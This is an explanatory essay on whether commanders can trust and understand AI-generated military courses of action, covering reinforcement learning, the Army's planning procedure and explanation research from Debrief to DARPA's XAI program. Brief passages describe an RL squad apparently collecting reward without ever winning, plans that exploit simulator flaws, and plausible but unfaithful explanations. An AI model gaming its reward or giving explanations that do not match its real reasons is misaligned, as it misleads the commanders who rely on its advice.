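# Explainability and Commander Trust in Machine-Generated Courses of Action

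## What are machine-generated courses of action, and what does it mean to explain one?

A course of action (COA) is one possible plan for accomplishing a military mission, described in enough detail for a commander to compare it with others. Military staffs traditionally write these plans by hand, which takes hours or days. Since the 1990s, researchers, many of them working for the US Army, have built software that drafts the plans or fills in their details. Such software is a decision-support system, which recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. Some newer methods give recommendations without reasons, and a research field has developed to supply the reasons afterward.

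A course of action specifies who goes where, and when, to carry out a mission. Suppose a battalion of several hundred soldiers has the mission "seize the bridge," which leaves those choices open. A road from the north is short but runs below a ridge that the enemy holds. A forest trail from the south hides the battalion but is slow enough to give the defenders time to reinforce. One course of action is "two companies attack along the road while a third fires on the ridge." Another is "everyone moves by the trail and assaults from the trees."

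*The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) defines a course of action (COA) broadly, as "a potential solution to an identified problem". In the military decision-making process (MDMP), the US Army's staff procedure for turning a mission into an order, the staff checks whether each candidate COA fits the available time, space and resources, then plays it against the enemy's likely responses. A COA is usually recorded as a map sketch with a written statement of the main tasks and their order. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) reports that a commander typically develops at least three COAs, which differ in the forces they use, the main effort or the terrain.

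### Three ways to produce a plan

The oldest approach is to write human knowledge into a program by hand and have the program search for a plan that fits it. Kott and his coauthors built one such tool, CADET. The commander enters a sketch and statement with 2 to 20 high-level tasks, and CADET expands them into up to 500 detailed actions, with routes, timings, expected losses and supplies. This takes about 20 seconds on a laptop, while a staff of three or four needs two to eight hours. But CADET does not invent the maneuver. In the bridge example, the commander would already have picked the road or the trail, and the tool would work out what that choice requires.

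Other programs of this family do search for the maneuver. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, describes a program that looks for the best places to put the platoons of a mechanized battalion against an advancing enemy. Sixteen platoons and 14 locations allow up to 14 to the 16th power placements, about two billion billion, which is far too many to try. The program starts with 256 placements spread across the possibilities and simulates the battle for each. It then makes new placements by moving one platoon or by mixing two of the better placements, simulates those, and discards the worst. With ten platoons, it needs to assess only about 4,500 placements. The loss figures come from US Army tables, so an officer who doubts a result can look up the entry behind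 it. The simulation also ignores terrain and weather, which is a large omission but one that a reader of the method can see.

Hand-written knowledge is hard to maintain. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) review several decades of military planning software and find that most of it has to be reworked by hand for each new weapon or tactic. The rule-based systems of the 1980s became impossible to maintain as their rules multiplied and interacted in ways nobody had predicted. As an alternative, the researchers explore deep reinforcement learning, in which the software learns its own behavior from simulated battles. They trained an "artificial commander" in an adapted version of the strategy game *StarCraft II* and in a military simulator, and report that it outperformed human and doctrine-based baselines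 without any expert knowledge written in. The scenarios were only partly realistic.

Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are the newest source of plans. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave two GPT-4 models excerpts from military doctrine, a mission, a list of units and a description of the terrain, which in their scenario was a river with four bridges. Within seconds the system produced several named plans, each with a short account of its strategy and a command for every unit, and the user could ask for changes in ordinary language. These accounts read like reasons for the plans, but they may not describe what actually produced them.

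Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations*, classify the field in a similar way. They credit rule-based systems with high interpretability, and systems that learn everything from raw input to final output with low interpretability. They consider this low interpretability a significant concern in a profession that demands accountability and justification from doctrine.

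### How deep reinforcement learning arrives at a choice

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. The learning program, together with whatever it controls, is called an "agent." *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a tactical prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute in which a simulated squad of about ten soldiers must destroy an enemy squad in a digital copy of a training village in California.

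The state is the situation at one moment, for instance the positions of both sides. An action is something the agent can do next, such as stepping in some direction or firing. The reward is a number that the designers attach to an outcome. Corbett's agent received +5 for destroying the enemy squad, −5 for losing its own, −0.50 for each soldier lost, and small amounts for moving toward or away from the enemy. The policy is the learned rule that maps each situation to an action. The actions are close to random at first, but training over many simulated engagements shifts the policy toward actions that have earned more reward. In this approach, a course of action is the sequence of actions the policy produces from the starting position.

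Rewards often arrive late. The battalion on the forest trail gains nothing until it reaches the bridge, so the agent needs some way to judge a move before the result is in. It uses a value estimate, a prediction of the total future reward from a situation or an action. For an action, the central formula is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action under consideration, and Q(s,a) is the value of taking that action in that state. The immediate reward is r(s,a). The next state is s′, a′ is any action available there, and "max" means the highest value among those actions. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action's value is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. This version assumes that each action has one certain result. Where chance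 plays a part, the formula averages over the possible next states, as in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013).

In an example with invented numbers, seizing the bridge earns a reward of 10 and γ is 0.9. The road leads straight to the bridge but carries a penalty of 4 for losses, so its value is −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. The trail carries no penalty at first, but assaulting the reinforced defenders from the edge of the forest carries a penalty of 3. That position is therefore worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6, which makes the trail worth 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the agent chooses the trail. If the designers had set the penalty for losses on the road at 3 instead of 4, the road would have been worth 6 and the agent would have recommended it instead.

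An untrained agent starts with arbitrary estimates of these numbers. After each move, it shifts its estimate slightly toward the value on the right-hand side of the formula. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives this rule under its usual name, Q-learning. With enough repetition, the estimates for the moves that lead to the bridge come to reflect the bridge's value.

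*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes basic Q-learning as keeping a lookup table with one entry for every pair of state and action. The bridge needs only a handful of entries, but a battlefield with exact positions for every unit needs more than any computer can store. Deep RL therefore replaces the table with a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") that turns any state, including states that never came up in training, into value estimates. Mnih and his coauthors did this with the raw screen images of seven Atari video games. Their network beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

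A network is harder to interpret than a table. In a table, a person can at least find the entry for "trail" and see which later entries were used to calculate it. A network computes its 5.4 from many unlabeled weights, none of which has to correspond to anything an officer would recognize, such as cover or surprise. Even in the small worked example, the figures 5.4 and 5.0 rank the two routes but give no information about the ridge, because losses, delay and the prize are combined into a single sum.

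A high value also does not guarantee a good plan. In Corbett's baseline run, the reward leveled off at an average of 7.75 after nearly four hours of training, yet the squad never destroyed the enemy. Someone who saw only the rising reward would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Corbett attributes the failure to training that settled too early on a locally optimal path, one better than similar paths but not the best available. The reward table suggests a possible mechanism. A step toward the enemy earned 0.002 and a step away lost only 0.0008, so a squad that moved back and forth would slowly gain reward until the engagement ended, and victory would end it. Corbett does not report whether the squad did this.

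### Four things people mean by "explanation"

Suppose the software recommends the trail and the commander asks why. People who discuss such explanations often misunderstand each other, because at least four different things can count as an answer.

One way to make a course of action explainable is to generate it with a model that people can read. If the policy were a short list of rules, such as "when the enemy holds the ridge and five hours of daylight remain, take the trail," the commander could read the rule and would need no further explanation. Saulières calls such policies inherently understandable; they may take the form of rules, decision trees or equations.

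A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, and the original network remains as opaque as before. One common technique is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network in a form people can read. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that even if the surrogate performs well and agrees closely with the network, the person is reading an approximation, not the policy that made the choice.

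A justification is a reason the plan is good, such as "The trail hides the battalion from the ridge." Whether that is true doesn't depend on how the machine produced the plan, so a staff officer could write the justification without opening the software.

The cause is what made the machine choose the plan. The network may have responded to the ridge, or the defenders in its training simulator may never have reinforced the bridge, so that the trail always looked easy. In the second case, the trail would still hide the battalion and the justification would still be true, but it would have had nothing to do with the choice. Researchers use the word faithfulness for how closely an explanation matches what caused the output. Milani and colleagues warn against plausible but unfaithful explanations because they can increase people's trust in an agent without giving them grounds for it.

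How much the difference matters depends on what the commander wants to know. To judge tonight's plan, a sound justification that the staff has checked may well be enough, whatever its source. To judge whether the same software is worth consulting next week, at another river against a quicker enemy, the commander needs to know something about what caused the recommendation, or to have a long record of results under similar conditions. If a network favored the trail because its simulated defenders never moved, it will fail against the quicker enemy, and a justification based on tree cover won't warn the commander of this, even if it is accurate.

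### Trust, reliance and the two questions

The word "trust" is often used for several different effects that an explanation is supposed to have on the person who receives it. Trust is an attitude toward the software, while reliance is the act of following its advice. A commander with ten minutes left may follow a tool she distrusts because she has nothing better, and another who thinks highly of the same tool may overrule it out of habit. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of whether commanders followed the tool's advice.

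Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose an officer receives ten recommendations, eight of them right. Without explanations, the officer follows six, all of them right. With explanations, the officer follows all ten, which adds two good plans but also two bad ones. Accepting the bad ones is overreliance, but researchers who counted only acceptances would report a success. These counts are hard to make outside the laboratory because a battalion that takes the trail never learns what would have happened on the road. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from games, simulators and tasks with known answers.

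Whether commanders would accept strong but unexplained machine-generated plans is a separate question from whether they should. Officers might willingly accept plans they ought to refuse, or refuse plans that would have saved their soldiers. Experiments can help answer the first question, as can the experience of experts in other fields who met strong moves they could not explain. The second depends on how good the plans really are, what a track record can establish without reasons, and who is responsible for the result.

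## Why do military planners have to give reasons?

Armies asked human planners for reasons long before any software proposed a plan. In the US Army, a staff that follows the military decision-making process (MDMP) has to state its assumptions, why it rejected some plans, how it expects the enemy to respond and how it compared the remaining plans. If a machine proposes the plan, someone still has to supply those answers, or the commander has to do without them.

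### Where the procedure asks for reasons

The Lightning Press' *military decision making process mdmp*, an extract from a commercial handbook for staff officers, lists seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval and orders production. Stenson's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* (2022) reports that the Army moved the official procedure into its planning manual, FM 5-0, in May 2022. StudentBridge's *7 Critical Steps*, a less reliable source, dates the manual's latest edition to November 2024. The Lightning Press' *ADP 5-0, The Operations Process (July 2019)* describes a separate publication, ADP 5-0, which contains the general principles of planning. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a reference guide for staffs, gives the working detail but predates the current manual.

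When a staff receives a mission, it warns its subordinate units and plans how to use the available time. The first serious need to give reasons comes in mission analysis, when the staff separates facts from assumptions. An assumption must be likely to be true and necessary for planning. A U.S. Army guide gives the example of a division commander who assumes that a battalion from the United States will be available in 30 days. This depends on several other assumptions about preparation, loading and travel time, working ports and airfields, the weather and enemy interference. The guide warns that an unstated assumption can be more dangerous than a stated one that turns out to be wrong.

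During the same step, the staff proposes criteria for comparing the plans later, and the commander approves them. Each criterion needs a name, a definition, a unit of measurement, a benchmark and a rule for which direction is better. One sample criterion counts casualties over the whole operation, with 136 as the benchmark and fewer as better. "Number of platoons" would be a bad criterion because it doesn't specify where and when the platoons fight. The Army wants the criteria settled before the staff analyzes any plan, so that nobody can choose them to suit a plan they already like.

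The staff then develops the plans and screens each one with five questions:

- Is it feasible with the resources available?
- Is it acceptable, meaning worth its cost or risk?
- Is it suitable, meaning that it solves the problem and is legal and ethical?
- Is it distinguishable from the other plans?
- Is it complete from start to finish?

A plan that fails any of these tests cannot go forward, and the staff repeats the tests as the plan changes. When the staff briefs the surviving plans to the commander, it must present each plan's assumptions and risk.

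COA analysis tests the plan more than any other step. It is usually a war game, in which the staff gathers around a map and plays the operation in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. Suppose the battalion at the bridge is testing the attack along the road. The operations officer describes the action: two companies advance while a third fires on the ridge. The intelligence officer, who plays the enemy, reacts by moving most of the defenders from the ridge to the bridge. In the counteraction, the staff improves its original move, perhaps by shifting the third company's fire to the bridge sooner. The leader of the war game then rules on what happened. A calculator can estimate casualties from each side's combat power, but the leader has to judge the effects of morale and weather. Marine planners use the same turns and add a civilian reaction, according to the Marine Corps Association's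 *Marine Corps Planning Web*.

By the end, the staff has a record of what the enemy could do to the plan and why the plan should survive it. The U.S. Army allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. Three turns therefore take two to two and a half hours, and playing three turns for each of three plans takes at least six hours. For a battalion, one turn covers four to six hours of fighting.

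The staff must wait until the step after the war game to compare plans with each other, which it commonly does with a scoring table called a decision matrix. At COA approval it presents the comparison in a decision briefing and recommends a plan, which the commander can accept, change or reject. Orders production turns the chosen plan into instructions for every unit.

### A decision matrix and what a commander can do with it

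In this example, the staff compares two plans for the bridge. Plan A attacks along the road, and plan B goes by the forest trail. The staff ranks the plans on three criteria, with 1 for the better plan. It then multiplies each rank by the weight of the criterion and adds up the results. The plan with the lower total wins. The weights and ranks here are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Rank of A | Rank of B | Weighted A | Weighted B |
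|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Losses | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Simplicity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 8 | 10 |

The staff recommends the road. The commander, who has no replacements coming for a month, thinks a weight of 2 for losses is too low and raises it to 5. Plan A, the trail, now scores 3 + 10 + 1 = 14 and plan B, the road, scores 6 + 5 + 2 = 13, so the trail ranks first.

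She can also work out the weight of losses at which the recommendation changes. If L is that weight, plan A totals 4 + 2L and plan B totals 8 + L, and the two are equal when L is 4. That is the combined weight of speed and simplicity, the two criteria on which the road is better. The choice therefore depends on whether losses matter more in this operation than speed and simplicity together, which a commander is well placed to judge.

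She can also challenge a rank. If an engineer reports that the trail is firmer than the staff believed, plan B might become faster, and it would then win 7 to 11 even with the original weights. She can notice that surprise is missing from the list, and she can ask how large the differences are, because ranks don't show them. Plan A gets the same 2 for losses whether it loses two more soldiers than plan B or two hundred more, which is one reason to put the casualty estimates next to the ranks.

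A bare recommendation to take the road allows none of this. The commander can accept it, reject it or ask for another. The designers of a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning also weight the criteria, through the rewards and penalties they choose, but she cannot change those weights at the briefing. Someone would have to alter the reward and retrain the network, and training took hours even for Corbett's small squad. Designers can build a system that keeps a separate estimate for each criterion, but the standard design keeps only a single sum.

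### What the reasons are for

The table helps the commander choose, but the staff's reasons have other uses, and a learned policy serves some of them better than others.

Planners give reasons partly to expose hidden assumptions. Once the staff has written "the defenders will need six hours to reinforce the bridge," the intelligence officer can object and the commander can send scouts to check. A policy also depends on assumptions, which are built into the simulator that trained it, the enemy's behavior there and the reward. The designers can document all of these, and a staff should insist that they do. But a full list of the simulator's assumptions could run to thousands of items, and it would not show the staff which ones led the policy to choose the trail.

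Reasons also help when the plan breaks down. During planning, the staff writes down what would make the commander change course, in a table of "if" and "then" entries that the U.S. Army calls a decision support matrix. In one Army entry, if the enemy breaks through a certain line and the 1st Battalion is down to 60 percent of its combat power, the commander sends the reserve to that battalion's area. To write such an entry, the staff has to know what the plan depends on. A learned policy has the advantage that it can produce a new move every few seconds, while a staff can prepare for only a handful of contingencies. However, the policy also produces moves in situations unlike anything in its training, and those moves look no different from good ones. The commander also can't tell beforehand where the policy would send the reserve unless the staff runs it through many simulated battles.

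The people who carry out the plan also need reasons, so that they can act sensibly without new orders. The commander's intent states the purpose of the operation, the key tasks and the result the commander wants in three to five sentences, which leaders two levels down have to be able to understand. The U.S. Army gives the example of an enemy unit that suddenly moves off an objective. The order "attack the objective" doesn't settle what the attacking force should do next, because it should follow the enemy if its purpose is to destroy them, but take the objective and stay if its purpose is to hold the ground.

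Commanders at brigade level and below write their own overall intent before the staff develops any plans, so a machine doesn't need to supply it. But the staff must also give a purpose for every subordinate unit's task, and a policy of the kind Corbett trained outputs only movements and shots. If a company knows it is firing on a ridge so that two others can use the road, it will shift its fire when the ridge turns out to be empty. Without knowing that purpose, it may keep shelling the empty ridge, and if the enemy has jammed its radio, it won't receive updated instructions from the policy.

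Finally, commanders have to answer for their decisions. The U.S. Army expects them to be able to explain risk to other commanders and civilian leaders, including where it comes from and how they judged the chances of success. A policy can leave a better record for an inquiry than a staff does, because software can log the exact situation, the recommendation and the value estimates, and engineers can often reproduce the output months later, whereas officers forget. The log proves what the machine recommended, but the commander is still responsible for the decision, and telling a minister that the road had the higher value estimate does little to explain why forty soldiers died on it.

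### How good are the staff's own reasons?

It would be unfair to hold software to a standard that human staffs don't meet in practice. An officer may choose a plan by instinct and find the arguments for it later. The U.S. Army plainly expects this, since several of its rules for war games exist to limit it. It tells participants not to let a sense of what the commander wants influence the analysis, not to reach a conclusion early and then collect facts to support it, and not to defend a plan because they wrote it. It also asks them not to get frustrated with the intelligence officer for playing the enemy well.

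Staffs also skip steps. When time is very short, a commander may order the staff to develop a single plan, often based on the commander's intuition and experience. The commander tests it mentally and hands it to the staff to refine. The staff doesn't use the matrix because it has no other plans to compare, and a commander who has taken part throughout can decide without a detailed briefing. Even with more time, the work can become a formality. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduces an Army handbook meant to reverse negative trends that observers had seen in training exercises, and reminds staffs that the procedure is more than a "check the box staff exercise."

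The decision matrix is the easiest part to abuse. Anyone who prefers the trail can set the weight of losses above 4, and that preference will then look like the result of a calculation. Fixing the weights before the plans exist helps, but it doesn't fully prevent this. Commanders may adjust the weights according to their own experience. They also issue planning guidance at about the time they approve the criteria, and that guidance can name plans for the staff to consider and rule out others, so commanders may already have a favorite. When the staff later briefs its finished plans, the agenda includes "refined" evaluation criteria. Honest staffs can also get the weights wrong. In April 2016 the U.S. Army issued a change to *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), the manual that then contained the MDMP, partly to correct errors in how to weight evaluation criteria.

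These weaknesses are serious, but they do less damage than they seem to, because other people can test the reasons. This protects the commander even when the person who offers the reasons is biased. If an officer justifies a plan afterward by saying that the trail is hidden from the ridge, that may not be why the officer liked the plan, but the commander can still check whether the trail is hidden. A rigged weight is written down, so the next officer can dispute it.

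If that is right, the staff can do much of what the MDMP requires for a machine's plan too. They can screen it with the five questions, write down what would have to be true for it to work, and war-game it against an intelligence officer trying to defeat it. None of this requires access to the network. These checks use up some of the time the software saved, since drafting may take seconds but a three-turn war game still takes two hours or more.

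War-gaming a machine's plan is an unreliable check when the plan is better than the staff can see. If the machine recommends an attack that looks reckless and the war game goes badly, the machine may have exploited a flaw in its simulator, or the plan may be excellent and the officers may have misjudged the enemy's reaction. The commander could ask a human planner what the staff had missed. A policy that outputs only moves and values doesn't provide that explanation, so the commander has to side with either the staff's analysis or the machine's record. The lack of reasons does the most harm in these cases, because a plan that the staff would have thought of anyway hardly needs an explanation from the software.

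### Gallitelli's case against planning by numbers

Vincenzo Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, thinks the larger danger is that commanders will believe the machine's numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), he argues that war involves chance, bad information and human will, which no formula captures, and that AI makes it easier for officers to forget this. His main historical example is Vietnam. Under Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, the body count, or number of enemy dead, became a leading measure of progress. Units inflated their counts to please their superiors, and even an accurate count could not have measured the enemy's determination to continue. Gallitelli cites a later study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

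He sees the same mistake in COA-GPT, a language-model planner built by US Army researchers. Its developers run each plan in simulation and score it by total reward, friendly losses and enemy losses. The reward adds 10 points for destroying an enemy force or seizing key terrain and subtracts 10 for losing a friendly unit. He argues that a plan can therefore score higher by killing many defenders than by going around them, and that harm to civilians isn't counted. The simulation also assumes that the planner has every unit's location.

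Gallitelli accepts that software can offer dozens of plans where a staff produces two or three, and that this could let a commander act before the enemy does. But he wants commanders to be able to trace the logic and assumptions behind a recommendation, and he wants doctrine to explicitly state their duty to question it and, if necessary, reject it.

His warning about measurement is sound, but it supports explainability less than he suggests. Every officer in Vietnam understood what the body count meant and how to calculate it, and it still misled them. An AI system that perfectly explained its plans in terms of a bad measure would mislead them too. The criticism also applies to the ordinary MDMP, which uses casualty benchmarks and calculators of relative combat power, and Gallitelli concedes that planners can't do without such figures. The human procedure adds a person who can point out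 that a figure leaves something out, and the staff can keep that person no matter what produces the plan.

Gallitelli also treats two separate faults, overfitting and unreadability, as nearly one. A model overfits when it matches its training examples but fails on new cases, and he writes that this contributes to the "black box" problem of unreadable decisions. But a model can have either fault without the other. His own example of overfitting is easy to read. Three products weigh 100, 150 and 200 grams and cost $1.00, $1.50 and $2.00, and he says an overfitted model might run a curve such as a parabola through them. (No parabola passes through all three points, because they lie on a straight line. A cubic could, and one such cubic would price a 120-gram product at $1.68 instead of $1.20.) An explanation can help someone notice overfitting, but the direct way to find it is to test the model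 on new cases.

The complaint about COA-GPT's scoring also needs qualifying because, by Gallitelli's own account, the simulation and scoring come after the commander has approved a plan. Poor measures would then give a false picture of how good the system is, but they would not necessarily have shaped the plan. In deep reinforcement learning, the reward directly shapes behavior, so his argument applies more strongly to learned policies than to COA-GPT. Reinforcement learning has the advantage in flexibility, however. Gallitelli notes that in simulated *StarCraft II* battles, systems based on it kept updating their commands, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start and lost more of its own forces.

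Some of his proposals don't depend on explanations, so a commander could use them without understanding the network. He would have the software attach a confidence estimate and a range of risk to each plan, and hand control back to a person whenever its uncertainty passes a set threshold. But if the software calculates its confidence using the simulator it was trained in, the simulator's errors will carry over into the estimate, and the software may not hand back control when it should.

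## How has defense research tried to make machines explain themselves?

Defense researchers were building explanation software by the early 1990s. The early systems explained the behavior of simulated pilots and soldiers whose knowledge had been written by hand by programmers. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds advanced research for the US military, paid for a much larger effort to explain systems that learn. Researchers in that effort tested explanations on about 12,700 people but never asked commanders to judge an operational plan.

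### A simulated pilot that answers questions

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a program that explains the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot called TacAir-Soar. Armed forces wanted simulated pilots for training and for testing tactics, and both uses require them to behave as real pilots would. Observers can't confirm this from behavior alone, because a pilot's behavior depends on how the pilot reads the situation and on goals that change from moment to moment.

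The simulated pilot ran on rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this." Builders of earlier systems had tried to explain decisions by printing the rules behind them, but Johnson notes that this tended to fail. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run of the simulated pilot, and a printout of them would have been full of programming detail without explaining why the rules were written that way.

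Debrief reruns the decision instead. In Johnson's example, a pilot on patrol sees an unknown aircraft on the radar, a surveillance plane confirms that it is hostile, and the pilot shoots it down. After the mission, the user selects the statement "I started using my weapons" and asks for the reason. Debrief retrieves its record of the situation at that moment, runs the pilot's decision procedure on a copy, and checks that the same decision comes out. Then it deletes facts from the copy one by one, rerunning the procedure each time. A fact mattered if deleting it changes the pilot's decision.

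Explaining this decision took seven altered runs, two to establish that the other aircraft mattered and five to find out which facts about it mattered. These facts included that the aircraft was hostile, the rules of engagement permitted an attack, and the pilot had already chosen an intercept path. Debrief also reported that in slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown toward the aircraft and closed the distance. The user could then ask why the pilot believed the rules permitted an attack. The answer was that the aircraft was hostile, the pilot had identified it electronically, and the surveillance plane had confirmed the identification.

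This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the situation would have changed the decision. There is good reason to think it is faithful, because Debrief runs the same procedure that made the decision. But Johnson warns that Debrief may miss cases where the pilot acted because some condition was absent. Deleting facts one at a time can also hide a cause when either of two facts would have been enough for the decision. If enemy guns and a minefield each ruled out the road to the bridge, deleting the guns would leave the choice of the trail unchanged, and the explanation might omit the guns.

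Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried the system. Johnson reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's performance and for building confidence in it. The pilots didn't much mind the clumsy English, but they kept wanting to question the claims inside the explanations, so Johnson added the option to ask about beliefs. The trial was meant to improve the design, and he gives no scores and no comparison with pilots who had no explanations. It is good evidence that professionals wanted to question the machine, but it does little to show that their added confidence was deserved.

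An engineer can also delete one of a neural network's inputs and run the network again. Debrief had an advantage because its record of the situation consisted of named facts, such as "hostile," that a pilot could recognize as reasons. If a network's input is the raw image on a screen, deleting one pixel may change its decision without giving anyone a usable reason.

### Full Spectrum Command and the explanations its developers removed

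*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) used the term "explainable AI" for part of Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game. The player is a captain who leads about 120 soldiers in urban combat by giving orders to platoons. The software breaks each order into smaller tasks. For example, "clear building" becomes "secure the perimeter" and "assault the building," and the software then divides the assault by floor and room. With so many steps between an order and a soldier's movements, players could feel that their orders made no difference, or blame the software for their own mistakes.

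The explanation system logs these steps, producing thousands or tens of thousands of records per mission. During the after-action review, the discussion that follows an exercise, the player can click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon, covering its mission, mission status, organization, casualties and ammunition. The software answers by filling in a prewritten sentence, for instance that the second platoon's mission is to clear a building in two steps.

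These answers describe what the platoon is doing but give little idea of why. Van Lent and his coauthors admit that the system can't tell a player why the platoon has to secure the perimeter before the assault, because its programmers specified the order of the steps but not the reason for it. The developers' preferred remedy was to write in the basic principles of infantry combat and have the software derive its behavior from them, though this would be more complex to build. The software could then answer a "why" question by retracing the derivation, and its explanations would be certain to match its behavior.

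Early versions also explained what squads and four-soldier teams were doing. The developers removed those explanations to keep the captain's attention on the platoons, and because the explanations exposed behavior that didn't match Army doctrine, which players could not have noticed by watching. Hiding these faults may be a reasonable shortcut in a training game, but in a planning tool it would keep the commander from seeing the departures from doctrine she would most want to question.

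The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003. Of the soldiers who used it, 88 percent called its realism excellent or adequate, and 60 percent thought it had high training value, while 18 percent saw little or none. Van Lent and colleagues regret that the results include nothing about the explanations, which they planned to evaluate separately.

### Battle planners whose output officers could already read

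CADET, the planner that expands a commander's sketch into hundreds of detailed actions, presented its plans in a familiar format but had no comparable feature for answering questions. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) describes how CADET estimates the enemy's reactions, plans counteractions, and displays the result as moving units on a map or as a synchronization matrix, a table of what each unit does and when. An officer can check the table to see whether the artillery fires before the companies move.

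Ground, Kott and Budd (2016), in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, report that CADET compared favorably with human planners in experiments that were still under way. Another experiment showed that a system combining this style of planning with sketch-reading software could save a staff a great deal of time. The results also eased fears that such tools would stifle creativity in command. These findings concern the quality of the plans and the speed of planning.

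### DARPA's program for systems that learn

Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the hand-written systems proved too brittle for the real world. They add that the systems' explanations also fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is often a poor explanation. The learning systems that replaced them performed better but were much harder to understand.

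DARPA formulated its explainable AI program in 2015, according to XAITK, the public software toolkit that came out of it, and called for proposals in August 2016. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for applicants that month, Gunning (2016) listed the questions that users of an opaque system are left with: Why did you do that? Why not something else? When do you succeed, and when do you fail? When can I trust you? How do I correct an error? The first two are about a particular decision, while the rest are about the system's record and limits.

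The work ran from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built explainable learning systems. Gunning had told applicants to expect $800,000 to $2 million per team per year. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work.

DARPA set two problem areas. In data analytics, software searches video and other material and flags items, such as two trucks being loaded, for an intelligence analyst, who decides which to pursue and which are false alarms. In autonomy, an operator sends out a drone or similar machine trained by reinforcement learning. The machine later explains its actions in an after-action review, and the operator decides which tasks to give it in future. Three of the eleven teams worked on both areas, three on autonomy alone and five on data analytics alone.

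The teams followed three strategies, including interpretable models and model induction. Interpretable models learn a structure people can read, such as a list of rules or a model of causes and effects. In model induction, the teams varied an opaque system's inputs, observed its outputs, and inferred a model that approximates the system.

Deep explanation changes the neural network, or adds to it, so that it learns features people recognize or generates explanations alongside its answers. These methods vary widely in reliability. Gunning and Aha mention that a second network could be trained to write explanations, much as networks caption photographs, without identifying what the features inside the original network mean. For a bird classifier, the second network might write that a bird is a downy woodpecker because it has black and white feathers and a red spot on its crown. That could be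 true of the bird even if the classifier had relied on the tree bark in the background.

All three strategies rested on the assumption that models that perform better tend to be harder to explain. DARPA illustrated this with a graph that placed deep learning high on performance and low on explainability, with decision trees at the opposite end. The agency labeled the graph "notional," meaning that it showed an expected relationship rather than measurements. If the assumption holds for planning software, a commander who insists on explanations has to accept somewhat worse plans. DARPA wanted a range of methods so that users could choose their own balance between performance and explainability.

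Gunning (2017) listed each team's methods and proposed test problems in a program update also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Six teams worked on autonomy, the topic closest to machine-generated courses of action.

| Team leader | Planned route to an explanation | Proposed test problems in autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Train further networks to explain hidden parts of the first | Simulated drone flight, standard reinforcement-learning tasks |
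| Charles River Analytics | Experiment on the trained system to infer a causal model of it | *Minecraft*, *StarCraft* |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Combine neural networks with graphs and logic | Behavior of a humanoid robot |
| Oregon State University | Build an interface for test pilots to examine a learned program before accepting it | Custom-built real-time strategy games |
| PARC, a research company | Put a model of human cognition between the network and the user's display | Simulated drone flight |
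| Carnegie Mellon University | Design new reinforcement-learning methods that are easier to explain | Electrical grid, service robots, educational software |

The Charles River project, called CAMEL, revives Debrief's idea and applies it to neural networks. It looks for where a network represents concepts that people use, then systematically adds and removes those concepts to see how the output changes. The PARC team included a researcher from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Among the data-analytics teams, the defense contractor Raytheon BBN planned to give arguments against the rejected answers, much as a staff tells a commander why it dropped a plan.

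### How DARPA meant to measure an explanation

Gunning and Aha argue that an explanation's effectiveness depends on what it does for a person, so researchers can't measure it by examining the software alone. They list five things to measure: satisfaction (whether users find the explanation clear and useful), the user's mental model (their idea of how the system works and when it fails), task performance, trust, and the ability to find and correct the system's errors. Researchers can test a mental model by asking users to predict what the system will do next.

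Faithfulness has no category of its own. An invented explanation could score well on satisfaction, since people rate what they read and can't see what caused the output. It would be more likely to fail when users have to predict what the system will do in cases where the stated reason and the real cause would lead to different outputs. A prediction test can therefore detect invented explanations only if the researchers include such cases.

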